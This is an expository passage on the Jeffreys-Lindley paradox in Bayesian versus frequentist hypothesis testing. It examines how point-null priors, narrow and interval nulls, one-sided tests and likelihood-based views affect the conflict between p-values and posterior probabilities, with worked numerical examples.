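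No rule can set the prior probability of the null value for every problem. Berger and Delampady, whom Cousins quotes, say that tests of precise nulls are a prime example of a situation where "objective procedures do not exist". In *Comment* (2009), Lindley praised Jeffreys for putting a concentration of probability on the null value and added "no ignorance here". A lump expresses knowledge or opinion about a particular problem. Lindley had already argued in 1957 that confidence intervals are meant for people who start with no knowledge of θ, so their disagreement with a posterior that includes a lump is unsurprising. He thought only the conflict with the significance level remained.

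### Real effects close to the null value

José Bernardo, a leading Bayesian, objected to lumps because they make the test fail in a predictable way. If the true value of θ differs from θ0 by something on the order of 1/√n, the test will tend to wrongly accept the null. Bernardo found it hard to accept a method known to give the wrong answer in specific circumstances that nobody can control.

With the normal alternative prior and σ = 1, a θ that is 0.02 away from θ0 is two standard errors away at 10,000 measurements. The Bayes factor favours the false null whenever |z| is below 3.035, which happens in 85% of experiments. At a million measurements, the same effect is 20 standard errors and the test detects it easily. But an effect of 0.002 is then two standard errors, and the Bayes factor favours the false null in 96% of experiments.

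Significance tests also have trouble with effects of this size, since a 5% test misses an effect of two standard errors 48% of the time. But a non-significant result does not commit anyone to the null, whereas a high posterior probability does. In return, the Bayesian test rejects far fewer true nulls in samples of this size.

David Cox had raised a similar objection in 1959. When n is very large and the estimate is very close to zero, only two possibilities remain: θ is exactly zero, or it lies in a band around zero about 1/√n wide. The prior puts very little probability on that band, so choosing this prior partly settles the question in advance. With the normal prior and 10,000 measurements, values within two standard errors of the null value get only 1.6% of the alternative's prior probability.

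At the meeting, Good suggested that the density of the alternative prior should perhaps rise to infinity at zero, so that enough data could reveal even a very slight effect. Savage conceded to Cox that people are often less opposed to values near zero than the simple models of their opinions imply, but he did not think this justified a method incompatible with every prior.

Cox's and Bernardo's objections concern values near θ0 as much as θ0 itself. A geneticist can put 11/12 on a rate of exactly 1/2 and still think rates of 0.49 are common among the remaining pairs. The remedy is then to give those values more of the alternative's probability. Bernardo later accepted that scientists sometimes want to explore a sharply concentrated prior, but said they often want an analysis that does not assume such knowledge. The lump does not give them that analysis.

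### Whether the lump creates the conflict

Defenders of significance tests often blame the conflict on the lump. In *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018) traces the common complaint that p-values overstate the evidence to a prior that puts a lump of 1/2 on a point null or a tiny interval around it. Someone who rejects that prior has no reason to accept the complaint. *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) supports this diagnosis by showing that when the null covers a range, such as all values up to θ0, its lowest posterior probability within many classes of priors equals the p-value.

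Lindley called the lump essential to the paradox, although Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the effect can occur without one. The disagreement is over whether the lump is a mistake. Spanos (2019) argues in *Revisiting the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that it is, using an example from Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly 1/5 of particle collisions will be of type A. Of 527,135 collisions, 106,298 are of type A, 871 more than predicted. The excess is three standard errors, with a p-value of 0.0027, but the Bayes factor favours the theory by about 8 to 1 when the alternative prior is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

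Spanos calls this a fallacy of acceptance, which means treating a failure to discredit the null as evidence that the null is true. The same data are 89 times as probable under a rate of 0.20165, the observed proportion, as under 0.2. Spanos asks how they can be evidence for 0.2 when so many nearby values fit them better.

Robert replies that we use a test to answer a question posed before anyone saw the data. Theory had singled out 1/5 in advance, whereas 0.20165 came only from the result, so nobody would have put a lump of prior probability there before the experiment. Spanos also objects that the posterior probability of the null tends to 1 whether the null is true or false, but this happens only in the limit where z stays fixed as the sample grows. If the rate were 0.20165, further collisions would soon turn the Bayes factor against 1/5.

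Spanos has a better case against the other half of the prior, which is spread over the alternatives to 1/5. Only 0.4% of that half's probability lies between 0.1996 and 0.2037, the range of rates that Spanos finds the data to support. Stone made the same diagnosis, and warned that a Bayesian who moved probability towards 1/5 after seeing the result would be admitting that the original prior was not a real opinion. But a physicist might have thought from the start that any departure from 1/5 would be small. If the alternative prior covers only rates from 0.19 to 0.21, the same collisions favour the alternative over the theory by about 6 to 1. Both analyses put the same lump on 1/5, so the difference in their results comes from the width of the alternative prior.

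## Replacing the exact value with a narrow range

Someone who doubts that any effect is exactly zero may still think that a particular effect is probably tiny. Their prior would have no lump at θ0 but might have a narrow peak there. Lindley suggests that the paradox would not arise with such a prior, because it is "essential that the concentration on the null value exists". Wagenmakers and Ly disagree. They replace the lump with a smooth curve and find that the Bayes factor can still favour the null when the significance test rejects it.

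### A smooth peak in place of the lump

In this version, θ is never exactly θ0. Under the null, θ comes from a normal distribution with mean θ0 and a small variance g0. Under the alternative, the distribution has the same mean but a larger variance g1. Wagenmakers and Ly call the first hypothesis a "peri-null", though "narrow null" is a plainer name.

With σ = 1, the Bayes factor follows from the way z varies under each hypothesis. Measurement error gives z a variance of 1. The spread of θ adds ng0 under the null and ng1 under the alternative, because z expresses distances in standard errors of 1/√n. The Bayes factor is the height of the null's normal curve at the observed z, divided by the height of the alternative's:

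Bayes factor = √[(1 + ng1)/(1 + ng0)] · exp(−(z²/2) · [1/(1 + ng0) − 1/(1 + ng1)]).

Setting g0 to zero gives the formula for an exact null. With any positive g0, both fractions in the exponent shrink to zero as n grows and z stays fixed, so the exponential tends to 1. The square root, and therefore the Bayes factor, tends to √(g1/g0). This limit is the same for a p-value of 0.05 as for one of 0.001. At any finite n, the Bayes factor is below the limit, because the square root is below it and the exponential is at most 1.

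In one of their examples, g0 is 0.1 and g1 is 1, which gives a limit of 3.2. In another, g0 is 0.05 and the limit is 4.5. If the prior odds are even, the null's posterior probability can therefore reach at most 76% in the first example and 82% in the second.

A narrower null can gain much more support. The table uses g0 = 0.0001 and g1 = 1, so the standard deviation of θ is 0.01 under the null and 1 under the alternative. z is 1.96 in every row.

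| Measurements | Standard error | Bayes factor, exact null | Bayes factor, narrow null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 147 | 98 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,465 | 100 |

At 10,000 measurements the narrow null fits the data better than the exact one, because it includes effects such as 0.01 and 0.02, which are closer than zero to the sample mean of 0.0196. This advantage lasts until about 416,000 measurements. By then the sample mean is only 0.003, and much of the narrow null's probability lies on values too far from θ0 to fit the data. Averaging over those values lowers the narrow null's likelihood, just as it lowers the alternative's.

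### How much of the conflict survives

The weak conflict remains in full. Whenever g1 is larger than g0, a big enough sample will give a result that is significant at the 5% level and has a Bayes factor above 1 for the narrow null. Wagenmakers and Ly call this condition "so mild as to be almost tautological", since a sceptic's prior is bound to be more concentrated near zero than a believer's.

The strong conflict can still occur only if the null is narrow enough. At the 5% level with even prior odds, the Bayes factor has to reach 19, so the alternative's standard deviation must be more than 19 times the null's. In both of their examples, the ratio is far too small. In the table's example, the ratio is 100, and the strong conflict appears at about 6,200 measurements, well below the 16,816 that an exact null requires. But the same narrow null could never produce a strong conflict at the 0.1%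 level, which requires a Bayes factor of 999, whereas a lump on the exact value can produce one at any level if the sample is large enough.

The prior probability c now also affects how probable the null can become. The posterior odds on a narrow null tend to √(g1/g0) · c/(1 − c). If √(g1/g0) is 100, a null that starts at 10% can rise to 92%, but one that starts at 1% can rise only to 50%. With a lump of either size on the exact value, the null's probability would approach 100%.

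The p-value in these comparisons is still calculated for the exact value θ0, although the null hypothesis is now a narrow range. Under the narrow null in the table, with 10,000 measurements, z has a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, so a z of 1.96 has a p-value of about 0.17. With a million measurements, the p-value is about 0.85. A significance test of the narrow null would therefore lead to the same conclusion as the Bayes factor, that these results are no reason to reject it.

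For a fairer comparison, suppose that each result is just significant against the narrow null, so that z = 1.96√(1 + ng0). As n grows, the Bayes factor then tends to

√r · exp(−1.92(1 − 1/r)), where r = g1/g0.

This is 0.56 for the first of the two examples and 0.72 for the second, so the conflict disappears in both. It is 14.7 for the example in the table, which raises the probability of the null from 50% to 94%. When both methods test the same narrow null, a weak conflict in the limit requires the alternative to be about 6.5 times as wide as the null, and a strong one about 130 times as wide.

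Wagenmakers and Ly could fairly answer that researchers test the exact value, not a narrow range, and take a rejection as evidence of an effect worth reporting. A sceptic who expected effects of about 0.01 may have predicted the same data far better than someone who expected effects of about 1. The example is a good objection to treating rejections this way, but it is weaker support for the claim that the two methods must disagree about a hypothesis without a lump.

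With unlimited data, the Bayes factor tends to a finite limit, the ratio of the two prior densities at the true value of θ. For the priors in the table, the limit is 100 to 1 for the null if the true effect is zero, about 14 to 1 for the null if it is 0.02, about even if it is 0.03, and about 2,700 to 1 against the null if it is 0.05. Bernardo's complaint that a lump makes the test accept a false null when the effect is tiny no longer applies, because the null is now that the effect is tiny. But if the two hypotheses start at even odds, no amount of evidence can make the narrow null almost certain. Jeffreys would have found this unacceptable, because he wanted the probability of a law of nature to be able to approach certainty.

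### When a lump is a good approximation

Berger and Sellke accept that exact nulls are rarely realistic. They treat the point null as a convenient approximation to a small interval around θ0, and the lump c as the prior probability of the whole interval. The approximation works if the likelihood hardly changes across the interval, because the data then support every value in it almost equally.

Cousins expresses the condition in terms of three scales. The first is the width of the null, ε0, the range of values that count as θ0 for the purpose of the test. The second is the total measurement error, σtot, which equals σ/√n in the running example. The third is the width of the alternative prior, τ. The paradox arises when

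ε0 ≪ σtot ≪ τ,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The Bayes factor for the null is then proportional to (τ/σtot) · exp(−z²/2), and the constant depends on the alternative prior's shape.

The left-hand inequality lets a lump replace the null's true shape, and the right-hand one makes the penalty on the alternative large. In the table, ε0 is 0.01 and τ is 1. With 100 measurements the error is 0.1, which is ten times ε0 and a tenth of τ, and the exact and narrow nulls give almost the same answer. With 10,000 measurements the error has fallen to the width of the null, and a lump no longer approximates the null well. With a million, the error is much smaller than the null's width, and the Bayes factor has nearly levelled off at τ/ε0.

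The accuracy of the approximation also depends on z. At z = 1.96, a null with a standard deviation of a tenth of the standard error gives a Bayes factor that differs from the exact null's by 1%. With a standard deviation of half the standard error, the difference is about 31%. At z = 5, the same two nulls give Bayes factors 1.13 and 11 times the exact null's. A result five standard errors from θ0 is extremely improbable if θ is exactly θ0, but much less improbable if θ can be half a standard error away.

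Cousins also argues that the paradox does not need the limit Lindley used to derive it, in which the sample grows for ever. There need not be a sample size at all, because only the error's size relative to the other two scales matters. In the kaon search, the null's width ε0, the error σtot and the alternative's width τ were about 10⁻¹⁷, 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸. The error was about a million times the width of the null, so a lump is an excellent approximation even for a physicist who accepts that the true rate may not be zero. The error was also about a thousandth of the width of the alternative, so if the constant is about 1, a result three standard errors from zero would favour the null by roughly 11 to 1.

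Using an exact null to approximate a narrow range is much less secure in a large survey. Suppose that a psychologist's null means "an effect of no more than about 0.01 standard deviations". With an exact null, the significance test and the posterior probability first conflict strongly at 16,816 measurements, when the standard error is 0.0077. At that size the data can already distinguish between values that the psychologist meant to treat as equivalent. Anyone who uses a lump merely for convenience therefore needs to check the approximation at the large sample sizes where Lindley's result is most striking.

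### What "essential" can mean

Whether Lindley was right depends on what "concentration" means. Strictly, it means positive probability on the single value θ0, and Lindley seems to have intended this. In a 1986 comment that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, he wrote that the difference between the two methods depends on a "sharp" prior, one that gives θ = 0 a probability above zero.

Read strictly, the claim is false for a weak conflict, and also for a strong conflict at a given level if the null is narrow enough. A lump is not strictly necessary even for the full 1957 result, in which the null's probability tends to 1 at every significance level and for every c above zero. A normal curve cannot produce that result, because its height at θ0 is finite, but a curve that is infinitely high at θ0 can. Suppose that under the null the density of θ is proportional to 1/√|θ − θ0| within 0.01 of θ0, and zero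 elsewhere. The probability of any single value is still zero. Against the normal alternative with standard deviation 1, the Bayes factor at z = 1.96 grows without limit as n^(1/4), reaching about 550 at a hundred million measurements, so the probability of this null tends to 1.

The full result requires a null whose density near θ0 becomes infinitely greater than the alternative's. A lump is the simplest way to meet that requirement. A density proportional to the inverse square root of the distance from θ0 would also meet it, but it is hard to think of a theory that predicts one, so a lump is probably the only option that scientists have reasons to use.

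On a looser reading, a concentration is any marked excess of probability close to θ0, and the narrow null has one too. With c = 1/2 and the priors in the table, 48.5% of the prior probability lies within 0.02 of θ0, whereas the alternative on its own would put 1.6% there. Wagenmakers and Ly's example therefore still has a concentration without the lump, and on this reading it supports Lindley. If g0 were equal to g1, the excess would vanish and the Bayes factor would be 1 for any data.

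A sharp enough peak in the prior around zero has nearly the same consequences as a lump at exactly zero. To remove the conflict, a critic who says that no effect is exactly zero also has to argue that values very close to zero deserve no special probability. That is plausible for the difference in income between two towns, but much less plausible for the effect of a homeopathic pill.

### An interval with its own prior probability

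A narrow null has no boundary, so it overlaps with the alternative. Under an interval null, θ lies within a stated distance δ of θ0, and under the alternative it lies further away, so the two hypotheses do not overlap.

Berger and Sellke prove that some of their results for point nulls also hold unchanged for intervals. They give the interval a prior probability c and let the distributions inside and outside it take any shape that is symmetric about θ0. If the sample mean is at least one standard error beyond the edge of the interval, the lowest possible posterior probability of the null is the same as for a point null, which is 0.227 at z = 1.96 and c = 1/2. This is because the likelihood curve bends upwards in its tail, so two values at equal distances on either side of θ0 have an average likelihood at least as high as that of θ0. The null's posterior probability is therefore lowest when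 the distribution inside the interval puts all its weight on θ0.

The theorem answers the objection that the gap between p-values and posterior probabilities can be dismissed because exact nulls are unrealistic. If δ is fixed, however, the theorem does not extend to the limit where the sample size grows while z is held fixed. With σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and z = 1.96, its condition holds up to 92 measurements. Beyond 384, the sample mean is inside the interval.

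Lovric thinks this movement into the interval removes the paradox. He proposes setting δ to the smallest effect that matters scientifically and replacing the significance test of θ0 with an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is then that the effect is at least as large as δ in one direction or the other. The test rejects both possibilities at the 5% level if the sample mean is more than 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of the interval. As n grows at a fixed z, the Bayes factor for the interval rises without limit, and the equivalence test eventually supports the interval too.

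The test supports the null only when the estimate is inside the interval and far enough from its edge, which takes about 1,300 measurements for δ = 0.1 and z = 1.96. Lovric writes as if falling inside the interval were enough. In the next table, the interval has a prior probability of 50%, spread evenly across it. The alternative has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, restricted to values outside the interval.

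| Measurements | Sample mean | p-value of the equivalence test | Probability that θ is within 0.1 of θ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 400 | 0.098 | 0.48 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.11 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | below 0.001 | above 99.9% |

With 400 measurements, the Bayesian is 93% sure that the effect is negligible, while the equivalence test provides almost no evidence that it is. Both methods address the same question, but the Bayesian began with half the probability on a short interval, an advantage that the equivalence test does not give it.

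The original conflict can return as well. In Lovric's limit, the sample mean stays 1.96 standard errors from θ0. Suppose instead that it stays 1.645 standard errors beyond the edge of the interval, so that a significance test of the interval null always gives p = 0.05. When the standard error is much smaller than δ, about 5% of the likelihood curve's area lies inside the interval and 95% outside, so the Bayes factor tends to

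(0.05/0.95) × (null density at the edge)/(alternative density at the edge).

With the same kinds of prior as in the table, this leaves the null with a probability of 38% when δ is 0.1, 87% when δ is 0.01 and 98.5% when δ is 0.001. In the last case, the null's probability is already close to that limit with a million measurements. It does not tend to 1, but this is still a strong conflict over an interval null. Lovric's claim that the paradox does not occur with interval nulls is therefore too strong. Whether it occurs depends on the interval's width and how much prior probability the interval receives.

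### Near the value but not equal to it

The disagreement goes away if the interval receives no extra probability. With a flat prior for θ, the posterior is a normal curve centred on the sample mean, and the probability that θ is within δ of θ0 is the area under that curve across the interval. For δ = 0.1, σ = 1 and z = 1.96, this probability is 0.17 with 100 measurements, 0.89 with 1,000 and almost 1 with 10,000. Each figure equals 1 minus the p-value of the equivalence test, apart from a negligible contribution from the far edge of the interval. The posterior probability therefore reaches 95% at about 1,300 measurements, where the test first succeeds at the 5% level.

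So a significant result can make it nearly certain that θ is close to θ0, even under a prior that never favoured values near θ0. Unlike Lindley's result, this involves no contradiction, because θ can differ from θ0 and still be near it. With θ0 at zero and 10,000 measurements, the 95% interval for θ runs from just above zero to 0.039, so every value in it is nonzero but within 0.1 of zero.

*When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) proves a general version for a true effect of fixed size that is not zero but is smaller than a fixed threshold. As the sample grows, the probability of both rejecting the point null and establishing that the effect is negligible tends to 1. For an effect of 0.02 and 100,000 measurements, z is typically about 6 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.014 to 0.026. Here z grows with the sample, whereas Lindley kept it fixed, but the two conclusions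 are compatible for the same reason.

The threshold δ has to stay fixed. If it shrinks in proportion to the standard error, the posterior probability of the interval stays the same for a given z. For example, an interval extending one standard error on either side of θ0 has a posterior probability of 17% at z = 1.96, whether there are a hundred measurements or a hundred million.

A prior without a concentration of probability at or close to θ0 still reproduces one part of Lindley's effect: a significant result can make values near θ0 more probable. With the normal prior of standard deviation 1, the probability that θ lies within 0.01 of θ0 is 0.8% before the data. After 10,000 measurements with z = 1.96, which is significant at the 5% level, that probability is 17%, about 21 times as high.

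As the interval around θ0 shrinks further, the ratio of its probability after the data to its probability before approaches the exact null's Bayes factor. In the example with 100 measurements, the ratio is 2.1 for being within 0.1 of θ0 and 1.51 for being within 0.01, and it tends to 1.50. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) uses this ratio to test whether a predictor has a nonlinear effect, replacing an exact zero with a tiny interval. In practice the interval can't be too small, because if the posterior is estimated by random sampling, few or no draws may fall inside it.

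The data therefore favour θ0 over most other values even without the lump. The lump turns that support into a high posterior probability for θ0 itself.

### Which question to ask

The exact and approximate questions have different answers, so neither kind of test can replace the other. Patra and Jha warn that a Bayes factor in favour of an exact zero does not show that an effect is negligible, and that an equivalence test does not show that it is zero. A small sample illustrates the first warning. If ten measurements have a mean of exactly θ0, the usual normal prior gives a Bayes factor of 3.3 for the point null. But under a flat prior, the probability that θ is within 0.1 of θ0 is only 25%, because the standard error is 0.32.

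Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox to confusing statistical significance with practical significance. He argues that people who name a sharp value usually mean to include values close to it. In the experiment with random event generators, the success rate was 50.018%, with a 99% confidence interval from 50.005% to 50.030%. If any rate between 49.95% and 50.05% counts as a half, the data support a half and the tiny p-value is irrelevant.

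Wijayatunga's general rule is less convincing. It accepts the null if the confidence interval overlaps the acceptable range, whereas an equivalence test requires the data to rule out larger effects. If a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses, the approximate 95% interval runs from 50% to 90%. With an acceptable range of 47.5% to 52.5%, the rule would accept the coin as fair, even though the data fit an 80% chance of heads just as well. This matters less in large samples, which Wijayatunga mainly has in mind. But the rule also sets the acceptable range as a percentage of θ0, so there is no range when θ0 is zero, the most common null value.

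Wijayatunga also argues that if z stays fixed as n grows, the sample mean must converge on θ0, so the null is true and the significance test has made one of the false rejections it allows. But Lindley's limit compares separate experiments, and in any one of them a small real effect could have produced the same z.

For researchers who only care about effects above a certain size, an interval is the better null. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) finds that a Bayes factor for a point null against a vague alternative becomes less useful as samples grow. It suggests that a region of practical equivalence, another name for the interval, could help to avoid cases like Lindley's. Lovric adds that δ is easier to defend than the width of a prior because it has a direct scientific meaning. But the choice of δ can still determine the outcome. With 1,000 measurements and z = 1.96,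 the flat prior gives the null a probability of 35% if δ is 0.05, and 89% if δ is 0.1.

Other researchers have no δ to propose, because even a tiny effect would matter to them. Cousins heads one part of his paper "No effect size is too small in core physics models", since a minute but well-measured discrepancy can be the first sign of new physics. Likewise, if thought alone shifted the success rate of the random event generators by 0.018 percentage points, the discovery would be extraordinary even though the practical effect would be negligible. An interval null would count that shift as no effect, so it is the wrong hypothesis to test for someone who wants to know whether thought can affect a machine at all.

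## Tests with no special value and tests with no prior

Researchers often want to know only the direction of an effect, such as whether a new treatment works better than the old one. The null hypothesis is then θ ≤ θ0 and the alternative is θ > θ0. Lindley's conflict disappears in such a one-sided test because both hypotheses cover a wide range of values and no single value is special.

### Testing for direction

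The one-sided p-value includes only results in the direction of the alternative, so it equals 1 − Φ(z), or 0.025 at z = 1.96. Under a flat prior, the posterior is centred z standard errors above θ0, so the posterior probability that θ is below θ0 is also 1 − Φ(z). The posterior probability of the null therefore equals the one-sided p-value at any sample size.

Under a proper prior without a lump, the posterior probability of a one-sided null approaches the p-value as the sample grows. For example, the one-sided p-value for a z of 1.96 is 2.5%. If the prior is normal with mean θ0 and the same standard deviation σ as a single measurement, that z gives the null θ ≤ θ0 a posterior probability of 8.3% after one measurement, 3.1% after ten and 2.6% after a hundred.

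Casella and Berger proved that, among all normal priors centred on θ0, the null's posterior probability can be no lower than the p-value, which it approaches as the prior widens towards a flat one. The same is true of all symmetric priors with a single peak at θ0. In a test of a point null, widening the alternative prior without limit instead pushes the null's probability to 1. The results differ because a single curve covers both hypotheses in a one-sided test, so widening it lowers the density equally on each side of θ0, and the density cancels out. Casella and Berger also considered widening the prior on one side alone, which pushes the null's probability towards 1 if that side is the alternative and towards 0 if it is the null.

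The statistician James Dickey, commenting on the paper, thought it strengthened the case against p-values, because if the p-value is the lowest probability any of these priors can give the null, every realistic prior gives it a higher one. Casella and Berger replied that the p-value at least lies on the edge of the Bayesian range, whereas for a point null it lies far outside. For some other error distributions, the p-value lies inside the range. With a single Cauchy measurement one unit above θ0, for example, the p-value is 0.25 and the lowest probability is 0.22.

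The prior must also treat the two sides of θ0 alike. If a sceptic's prior density just below θ0 is ten times the density just above it, the null still has a posterior probability of about 20% when a large sample gives a p-value of 0.025.

### An election and a pair of treatments

Carl Morris, another commentator, gave an example in which the gap between the p-value and the posterior probability matters. A candidate, Allen, wants to know whether more than half of the voters support him. Past elections for the post were close, so Morris used a normal prior for Allen's support, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Three possible polls all give a one-sided p-value of about 0.021.

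Berger and Sellke answered with a problem that has the same numbers but a special value. Researchers compare two new treatments on pairs of patients and record which does better in each pair. There is a 50% prior probability that neither treatment works, in which case each wins half of the comparisons. Otherwise the win rate has the same normal prior as Allen's support. The last two columns of the table come from this exchange, which was printed with Casella and Berger's paper.

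| Sample size | Observed share | Probability that Allen lacks a majority | Probability that neither treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 20% | 44% |
| 200 | 57.5% | 4.7% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 52.3% | 2.4% | 39% |

In the election, the smallest poll gives the weakest evidence that Allen has a majority. A poll of 20 has a 2.1% chance of a result this good for him if voters are evenly split, and still only a 5.7% chance if his true support is 55%. Because the result is unlikely under both hypotheses, it does little to distinguish them. As the polls grow, the probability that Allen lacks a majority falls towards the p-value.

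With the treatments, the probability of no effect falls and then rises. At the same z, it would be about 65% with a sample of 20,000, while the corresponding probability for Allen would stay at 2%. The two problems share the data and the smooth part of the prior, so the whole difference comes from the lump.

Whether the test is one-sided or two-sided matters much less than whether the prior has a lump. Suppose negative effects are impossible, so the null is exactly zero and the alternative contains only positive values. If the null has a prior probability of 50%, a z of 1.645 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, but the null's posterior probability is at least 21% whatever the alternative prior. The null's probability also approaches 1 again as the sample grows with z held fixed. With 10,000 measurements, z = 1.96 and the positive half of the usual normal prior as the alternative, it is 88%.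 With the same data and the full normal prior without a lump, the probability that θ ≤ 0 is 2.5%.

Casella and Berger saw this as a reason to distrust lumps. They fixed the prior probability of θ ≤ 0 and the prior for positive values, and found that when the estimate is positive, putting all of the null's probability on zero, the value closest to the data, favours the null most. They concluded that a lump biases the prior towards the null as much as possible, and that putting 50% on a single point is not impartial.

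This conclusion follows if the original question was about direction. Berger and Sellke replied with the example of an experimenter who hopes to show that vitamin C helps against colds. Most people doubt that it does harm but think it quite possible that it does almost nothing. To represent that opinion, the probability of "no benefit" should be concentrated near zero rather than spread evenly over harmful effects. Berger and Sellke also pointed out that a reader now needs to know what kind of null a p-value refers to before judging its strength, and they counted this against p-values in general. James Berger repeated the distinction in 2003, writing that the disagreement arises mainly with precise hypotheses.

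### Two questions for one Bayesian

A one-sided p-value is approximately a posterior probability, so a Bayesian can reproduce the conflict without a significance test. Wagenmakers and Ly do this by using the same data to ask whether there is an effect and, if there is one, whether it is positive or negative.

They use a t-test, which replaces the known σ in z with an estimate from the data. Under the alternative hypothesis, the prior for the effect, measured in standard deviations, is a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with scale 0.707. They choose t at each sample size so that the odds of a positive effect against a negative one are always 48 to 1. The last three columns below assume a prior probability of 50% on no effect.

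| Measurements | t | Bayes factor for an effect | No effect | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.321 | 2 | 33% | 65% | 1.4% |
| 82 | 2.113 | 1 | 50% | 49% | 1.0% |
| 332 | 2.062 | 1/2 | 67% | 33% | 0.7% |

From the first row to the last, the evidence about the effect's direction stays the same, but the evidence about whether there is an effect reverses. At the same directional odds, it would take about 30,000 measurements to make "no effect" 95% probable. A positive effect would then have a probability of 4.9% and a negative one 0.1%.

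Wagenmakers and Ly call this state of belief counter-intuitive but not incoherent. The odds of 48 to 1 are conditional on an effect existing, so they can stay high even when an effect is improbable. In the same way, a detective can be sure that the butler is guilty if either the butler or the cook is, and still think that both are innocent.

In a passage that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, Jeffreys had already accepted the tail area as the probability that the true effect runs in the opposite direction from the estimate, but only when nobody is asking whether the effect is exactly zero. The all-Bayesian version therefore shows that the conflict does not depend on any peculiarity of p-values. That version still needs a lump of prior probability on zero to produce the probabilities in the "no effect" column.

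### The Bayes factor from a smooth prior

The Bayes factor in these tests, unlike the posterior probability, can be calculated without a lump. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior density at θ0 under the alternative is

g(θ0 | data) = f(x̄ | θ0) g(θ0) / ∫ f(x̄ | θ) g(θ) dθ.

Dividing both sides by g(θ0) leaves the Bayes factor for the null on the right:

Bayes factor = g(θ0 | data) / g(θ0).

This is the Savage–Dickey density ratio. It requires a prior density that is positive and continuous at θ0. If other parameters, such as σ, are also unknown, their prior under the null must equal their conditional prior under the alternative given θ = θ0.

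In the t-test example, the prior density at zero is 0.45. The posterior density there is half the prior density after 20 measurements, equal to it after 82 and twice as high after 332. For given odds on direction, zero lies a fixed number of standard errors from the centre of the posterior. As the sample grows, the posterior narrows and its height at that distance rises in proportion to √n, while the prior density at zero stays the same.

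Neither density involves c, the size of the lump. Cousins likewise notes that the effect of sample size on the Bayes factor does not depend on the prior probability of the null. Someone who rejects lumps could therefore calculate the same Bayes factor for θ0 and find that it grows without limit. On this view, Lindley's effect is already present in the smooth prior. Berger and Sellke caution that a Bayes factor without c still depends on g, so it is not a summary of the data alone.

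The objection is that a Bayes factor does not measure belief. Without a lump of prior probability on θ0, the posterior probability of θ0 stays at zero however large the Bayes factor is, so it cannot reach the 95% in Lindley's paradox.

Without a lump, it is also unclear why anyone should calculate the ratio at θ0 in particular. With 10,000 measurements, z = 1.96 and the usual normal prior, the density at zero rises by a factor of 14.7. But it rises by a factor of 100 at the sample mean, 0.0196, and it rises at every value between about −0.011 and 0.050. The Bayes factor compares zero with the average over the prior, not with nearby values, some of which gain more. Someone who considers zero just one value among many has no reason to pick it out of that range. Berger and Sellke conceded a similar point in their reply to Vardeman, saying that if θ0 is not special, one probably does not care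 how well it compares with the average.

Vardeman suggested a way to accept a null value without believing that it is exactly true. Suppose that the loss from keeping θ0 grows with the square of its distance from the true value θ, while the loss from rejecting it starts at some positive amount and falls as that squared distance grows. It is then best to keep θ0 whenever the expected squared distance is below a threshold set by the two losses. With a flat prior and σ = 1, the expected squared distance is (1 + z²)/n. If the threshold is 0.01, a result with z = 1.96 leads to rejecting θ0 with 484 or fewer measurements and to keeping it with more. The probability that θ equals θ0 is zero throughout. As in Lindley's paradox, the null can be kept despite a significant result, but here the reason is that θ0 is close enough for practical purposes.

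### Likelihoods without priors

Barnard interpreted the paradox using only the likelihood of the null, which rises without limit as n grows and z stays fixed. Lindley hoped this would undermine Fisher's defence of significance tests, which was that a significant result means either the null is false or something rare has happened.

The argument fails because the likelihood of the best-fitting value rises just as fast. The rise itself means little because the likelihood here is a probability density, which depends on how one describes the data. If the experimenter reports z instead, which carries the same information when n and σ are known, the density under the null is 0.058 at z = 1.96 for every sample size. Such arbitrary factors cancel only in a ratio of likelihoods. The ratio of the null's likelihood to that of the best-fitting value is exp(−z²/2), whatever n is. Cousins points out that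 this ratio, like the p-value, counts against the null, so it gives no conflict that grows with the sample.

Lindley's distinction between the observed result and more extreme ones is sounder, as an example from Berger and Sellke's reply to David Hinkley shows. A single measurement has an error between −0.5 and 0.5, with an almost flat density that falls from 1.01 in the middle to 0.99 at the ends. A reading 0.48 away from θ0 has a p-value of about 0.04, so the test rejects θ0 and the usual 95% interval excludes it. Yet no other value explains the reading noticeably better, because the likelihood of θ0 is 98% of the highest likelihood any value can have.

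This conflict between tail areas and likelihoods is real and does not depend on a prior, but it comes from an unusual error distribution rather than a large sample. With normal errors, some other parameter value always makes a result at the 5% level almost seven times as likely as the null does.

Good's argument about the student Simplissimus makes the sample size matter again by specifying the alternative hypothesis in advance. In his example, 16,700 tosses gave a p-value of about 0.01 but favoured a fair coin over one that lands heads 57% of the time. The comparison uses only the likelihoods of the two hypotheses, so it needs no prior.

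The same reasoning shows which rivals to θ0 a given p-value supports. The likelihood curve is at least approximately symmetric around the estimate, so the values that fit better than θ0 lie between θ0 and a point equally far on the other side of the estimate. For an excess of heads with p = 0.01, this range is 50% to about 75% in 100 tosses, 50% to 52% in 16,700, and 50% to 50.3% in a million. Good's example shows that a p-value does not fully allow for sample size for anyone with a particular rival in mind, although Fisher maintained that a correctly calculated one does.

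To go further, the argument needs some way of weighing the rival values. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time still fits the 16,700 tosses about 28 times as well as a fair coin does, but someone could fairly claim this as strong support for 51% only if they had proposed that value beforehand. If the alternative is just "not fair", likelihoods alone do not settle whether the shrinking range of values that fit better than 50% is worth taking seriously. The Bayesian calculation settles this with the prior over the alternative, which gives that range a small probability.

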